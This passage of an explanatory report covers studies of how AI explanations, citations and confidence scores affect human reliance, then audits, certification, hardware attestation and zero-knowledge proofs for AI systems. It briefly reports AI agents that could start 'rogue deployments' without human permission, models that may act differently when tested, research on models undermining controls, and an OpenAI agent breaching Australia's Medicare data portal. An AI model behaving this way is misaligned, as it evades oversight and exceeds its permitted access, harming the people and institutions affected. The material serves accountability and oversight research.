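Labels on AI-written text also tend to lower trust, but they do not necessarily help readers judge what is true. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and false science posts, with and without a label saying that AI had written them. The label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. A 2026 review from the Social Science Research Council found that labels reduce credibility modestly on average, though the effect varies widely. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that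 labelled messages were no less persuasive.

### Whether explanation helps people notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions.

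In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact model with its formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

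The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this mistaken price than those who did not. The difference was small (the reported statistics imply that seeing the formula explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses), but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people.

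The later experiments suggest that people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes because they had so much to read that they overlooked an apartment's unusual number of bathrooms. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were not property experts, who might have noticed the number of bathrooms anyway.

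In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined whether explanations help a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either makes alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people and would have done better still on its own. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews or to answer law-school admission questions. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task.

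On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the recommendation were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

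Explaining the AI's recommended answer helped people when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, an explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have made them more sceptical. The claim in the paper's summary that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct is therefore too general.

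### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 American adults, whose design and analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with the help of an AI that was wrong half the time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants agreed with the AI.

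| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Overall, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone, 48% with explanations alone and 45% with neither.

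Explanations that contradicted themselves could also help people catch mistakes. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83% when they were consistent.

The study used questions that most people got wrong unaided, and sources that were mostly accurate, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not.

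Citations can increase trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. People gave higher ratings to answers with one or five citations than to those with none, but five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. The effect was small, with the number of citations explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

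Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were links chosen at random from other people's questions. However, when people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, yet people did this for fewer than 10% of answers with citations. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show how often the extra trust was misplaced.

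### Visible reasoning and statements of confidence

The reasoning that many chatbots display can omit things that affected the answer, but it might still help a reader decide whether the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

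| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the AI's full reasoning made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. These people judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides. For full reasoning, then, the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference.

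With 25 people in each group, each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements. The main text reports no tests of statistical significance, and the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The experiment justifies further tests of two-sided explanations but does not establish that they work.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation to use. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which people handled an AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

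A confidence score gives users a reason to check some answers more carefully than others. But Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust without improving their decisions. People still could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong. The scores must also be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores before using them, and other research cited by Palod and colleagues found that language models often overstate their confidence. If a screening tool reports 90% confidence in its assessments, about nine in ten should be right, but an employer can hardly check this for the applicants it rejects.

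### Why the results differ

The effect of an explanation depends largely on whether it helps the user check the answer. A link to population figures lets someone test a claim about Brazil's population, while a well-written paragraph may only make the claim sound better. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model improved the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Persuasive explanations will improve people's accuracy whenever the model is usually right, so this result need not contradict the other studies. The volunteers' results on the model's wrong answers alone would show whether they could also spot its mistakes.

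Checking takes effort, and people often avoid it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, a medium-sized effect, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. Such a small study could have missed a modest change. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance but required more effort from them.

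The effect of an explanation also depends on a person's expertise. When participants in the exam experiment said they could not solve a problem, they judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. When they said they already knew the answer, they did best without an explanation, at 80%, though there were few such cases. An experienced recruiter might similarly do better reading an application than reading the tool's account of it.

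The effect of stakes is harder to assess because none of these experiments compared high stakes with low ones. Kizilcec's students needed their grades for a course certificate, while most of the other participants were online workers earning a few dollars. People might check more carefully when a job depends on the result. But participants in the beer and book review tasks learned after every decision whether they had been right, and recruiters rarely get that feedback.

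### Design choices

The evidence supports giving the recruiter something to check instead of a longer explanation. If the tool reports that an applicant has managed a laboratory, it should link to the sentence in her application where she states this. A claim that she has no laboratory experience has no sentence to link to, so the recruiter also needs the full text in the form the tool received.

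The recruiter should assess an application before seeing its score, and the tool should flag unusual applications, such as those in a format it rarely processes. The apartment experiments suggest that both measures would make mistakes easier to notice. The measures would also take up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, so an employer might use them only for applications near the cut-off and a random sample of the others.

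Before adopting any kind of explanation, the employer should give recruiters a set of applications, including some that the tool is known to have assessed wrongly, and count how many right and wrong assessments they accept. Asking recruiters whether they find the explanations helpful would not measure this, and might favour the most persuasive explanation over the most useful one.

Kizilcec's results support giving applicants a short account of the procedure first and keeping the detailed records separate. They do not justify withholding those records to preserve trust, since an applicant who discovers that the tool lost a page of her work history is right to trust it less. Employers should also disclose that they use the tool, even if this somewhat reduces applicants' trust in them, because applicants are likely to trust them even less if they learn about it from someone else.

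## Audits, attestation and cryptographic proof in place of inspection

A job applicant who learns that software scored her still has only the employer's word for how well it works. An auditor might examine the tool for her, or the tool's servers might produce a signed statement of the software they are running, which another computer can verify. Every such check covers a particular claim, and she still has to rely on somebody for the rest.

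### How much an auditor can see

An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the screening tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career break |
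| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible word | Detect a small shift towards lower scores that the printed score hides |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Switch off the feature that detects career breaks |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Read what the maker's own tests found before release |

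Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which is what outside auditors of the leading models mostly had at the time, is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and can easily miss rare failures, such as a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so cannot tell what would happen if a filter failed. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

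With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently by using gradients to find changes to an input that would push the output towards a failure. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards.

In their example of what internals can add, an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander. However, a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just told it, so few models would pass this test. The classifier may also fail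 because it is weak, even if the model does represent the user's politics.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and shows how that system behaves in practice. Black-box tests may not show this if the system recognises them and behaves differently. Otherwise, the paper's argument is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient on its own, since it treats such access as a minimum.

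For the screening tool, documents and staff interviews may be the most useful addition to black-box access, rather than the model's weights. Five hundred pairs of applications can show whether career breaks lower scores. But the municipality could not have used test applications to find out which candidates its supplier's human evaluators had scored. White-box access matters more when the feared behaviour is rare or the model might conceal it.

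Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room on site. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much confidence it supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are those the paper gave in January 2026.

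| Level | Typical access | What it could miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of the system and limited internal information | Differences between a company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or more, with some model internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
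| AAL-3 | Several years, with full internals and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and uses statistical tests of model identity to check that the audited model is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions and uses AI internally, since a model can cause harm before its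 release. Auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change.

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say payment should not depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They suggest publishing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. That limit may be hard to meet in a field with so few potential clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

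Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But the case for independence does not depend on their word, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

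### Frontier audits up to December 2026

Outsiders have now carried out several serious examinations of frontier companies, all of them voluntary. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

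The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact information about itself and could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its private information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. The report's conclusions may well be sound, but a reader cannot tell how much an auditor that pushed back harder would have published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October.

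An outside reviewer can sometimes publish a disagreement with the company. In May, METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's original review, which used unpublished material from Anthropic, found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms, which included a confidentiality agreement and a requirement that OpenAI's communications and legal team approve the published account.

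Government evaluators also depend on the companies' cooperation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that it did. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

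A newer approach places evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is training the model or using it internally. Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

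Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues they do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised.

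The scope of Apollo's work was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly describe the limits of its access. An auditor without that right might have had to choose between withdrawing and publishing a report that looked more thorough than it was.

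Evaluators' right to publish is contentious because information about a model's risks can overlap with trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence.

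Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### A compulsory audit for hiring tools

Since 2023, New York City has required a narrower audit to check whether automated hiring tools score job applicants fairly, which none of these examinations was designed to do. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results.

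For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest group's share above the median

If 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 45/54, or about 0.83. The law does not set a pass mark. It does not require figures for career breaks or for age, the subject of the largest claim against Workday. A penalty for career breaks might lower the ratio for women, but the audit would not identify the cause.

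Compliance is hard to measure. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it.

### Certification of a process

A certificate for an organisation's procedures is often cheaper than an audit of its models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certification body reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples its records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one, and several large software and cloud companies also have them.

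The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI systems' risks and effects, decide how to deal with them and keep records. It does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups. Suppose the screening tool's maker requires every new prompt to be tested for bias and a manager to approve the result. The certifier finds a test and an approval for each of fourteen prompts. The last test shows that career breaks lower scores by 0.4 points, and the manager has written "acceptable". The maker has followed its process, so it can keep its certificate even though the tool still penalises career breaks.

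A certificate may cover one of a company's products and not another, so a buyer should also read its scope. The maker's certificate would not cover the company that supplies the model. Anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the certification body, which the maker pays, and the national accreditation body that supervises it.

The EU's AI Act has a separate procedure, conformity assessment, for assessing individual systems. The maker of a recruitment tool can carry it out without a notified body, so the CE mark on the finished product may reflect only the maker's own judgement.

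### Attestation by a secure processor

Audits and certificates say little about which software handles a particular request. Hardware attestation can establish this. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company introduced in 2024, is the best-known example in consumer AI. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own processor, and its main purpose is to assure users that nobody else, including Apple, can read them. In simplified form, it works like this:

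1. Apple adds a hash of each new version of the server software to a public log.
2. When a server starts, each piece of software checks the next before running it. The server records hashes of what it has loaded, known as measurements.
3. A secure processor in the server, the Secure Enclave, holds a private key that never leaves the chip. It signs the measurements together with a public encryption key for that server. A certificate from Apple confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
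4. The user's iPhone checks the certificate and the signature, then checks that the measurements match software in the public log.
5. If they match, the iPhone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If they do not match, it does not send the request.

Before any data leave the phone, it automatically checks that a genuine Apple server has started a publicly listed version of the software. The check does not verify that this version is free of bugs or that the model gives good answers. Other people have to look for faults, and Apple publishes copies of the server software and the source code of some components for them to inspect. It also offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each version, so a phone may rely on software that outsiders have not yet seen.

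Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, issues the certificates and writes the software on the phone that does the checking. They also have to trust the hardware to resist attack. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with such a key could sign false measurements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running it has.

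Attestation slows models only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024 and found that secure mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The engineering effort is harder to estimate. In 2025, Meta announced a system similar to Apple's for WhatsApp, and Google announced one for some of its AI features. The technique is less mature for auditing. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which secure processors protected both the model and the evaluators' tests, but the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

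Attestation could also let outsiders connect a published evaluation to the system in use. Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider let them do this. An auditor would examine the closed model that the screening tool uses and publish a single hash of its weights, system prompt and filters. The model's provider would then return a signed measurement with every score. The tool's maker could store the measurement with the applicant's score of 61, and an assessor could confirm months later that the audited model had produced that score. This would work only if the measurement covered the prompt as well as the weights and somebody saved it when the score was produced.

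### How a public log proves an entry

A phone can check a server without downloading the whole log, because the log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With eight software versions, the operator hashes each one to get *h₁* to *h₈*, then hashes the pairs to get *h₁₂*, *h₃₄*, *h₅₆* and *h₇₈*. Two more rounds produce a single hash for the whole log, called the root.

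To prove that version 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only *h₄*, *h₁₂* and *h₅₆₇₈*. The phone hashes version 3's entry to get *h₃* and then calculates:

*h₃₄* = *H*(*h₃*, *h₄*)

*h₁₂₃₄* = *H*(*h₁₂*, *h₃₄*)

root = *H*(*h₁₂₃₄*, *h₅₆₇₈*)

If the result matches the log's signed root, version 3 is in the log. Nobody has a practical way to find false hashes that would produce the same root.

Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes per proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each hash is 32 bytes, the proof takes up 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up 32 megabytes. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, in the same order.

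These proofs do not prevent an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to researchers and the other to a particular victim. To detect this, people in different places have to compare the roots they received. A log also does not stop its operator from listing malicious software, but it makes the software hard to hide if somebody checks the log.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights or relying on secure hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment *C*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves this statement:

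There are weights *w* such that commit(*w*) = *C* and model(*w*, *x*) = *y*

To construct the proof, the provider's software turns the calculation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. If the provider has cheated, at least one equation is false, meaning that its two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. The verifier compares the two sides at a point chosen at random from a set of *p* numbers, so a false equation passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is a million and *p* is about 2¹²⁸, this probability is less than one in 10³². The complete method also hides the model's weights from the verifier.

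The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the provider or the maker of its chips. The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 180 applicants would take 45 hours. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a single processor core. At that rate, a 200-token explanation of the applicant's score would take more than eight hours. More processors would shorten these times, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger. No major provider appears to offer such proofs to ordinary customers.

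A valid proof shows only that the committed model turned this input into this output. The proof would still be valid if the model penalised career breaks, or if the tool lost a page of the applicant's work history and the model scored the incomplete text. A provider could also prove that the committed model achieved a certain result on a fixed set of tests, which would be more useful to a buyer. Somebody would still have to decide whether those tests measured the right thing, and an auditor can do that better than a proof system.

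### Incident reports and notice

Audits, attestations and proofs concern a company's claims about its systems, but a person harmed by an AI system usually needs to hear first that something went wrong. OpenAI has started to publish such information. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Readers of these reports learn about kinds of failure that an audit might have missed. The number of reported cases depends partly on how carefully the company looks and what it chooses to publish, so it is not a failure rate. A company that reported no cases might have safer agents or might not be monitoring them. Readers have to trust the company to notice incidents and describe them honestly. Publishing the reports requires little beyond the investigation, though it may damage the company's reputation.

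A 2026 incident shows why publication is not enough. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

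During those months, the government did not know there was anything to ask about, so it could not ask OpenAI for the agent's records, check for itself what the agent had reached or decide whether to warn anyone. Better records at OpenAI would not have changed this. Evidence can also be lost during a delay, because the AI Act will require companies to keep logs for a minimum of only six months, and three months is half of that.

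Existing laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but the report often goes to an authority and not to the people affected. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a regulator within 15 days of learning of it. California's frontier AI law also sets a 15-day limit, for reports to the state's emergency services office, but it defines critical incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach with minor direct effects would probably not count. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

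All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the problem, so they do little if it doesn't monitor its systems. They should therefore come with a duty to monitor, and the notice should also go to whoever can act on it. If the screening tool's maker discovers that its software has been dropping pages from applications, it should tell every affected employer which dates, software versions and applications were involved. The employers should then tell the applicants while the jobs are still open.
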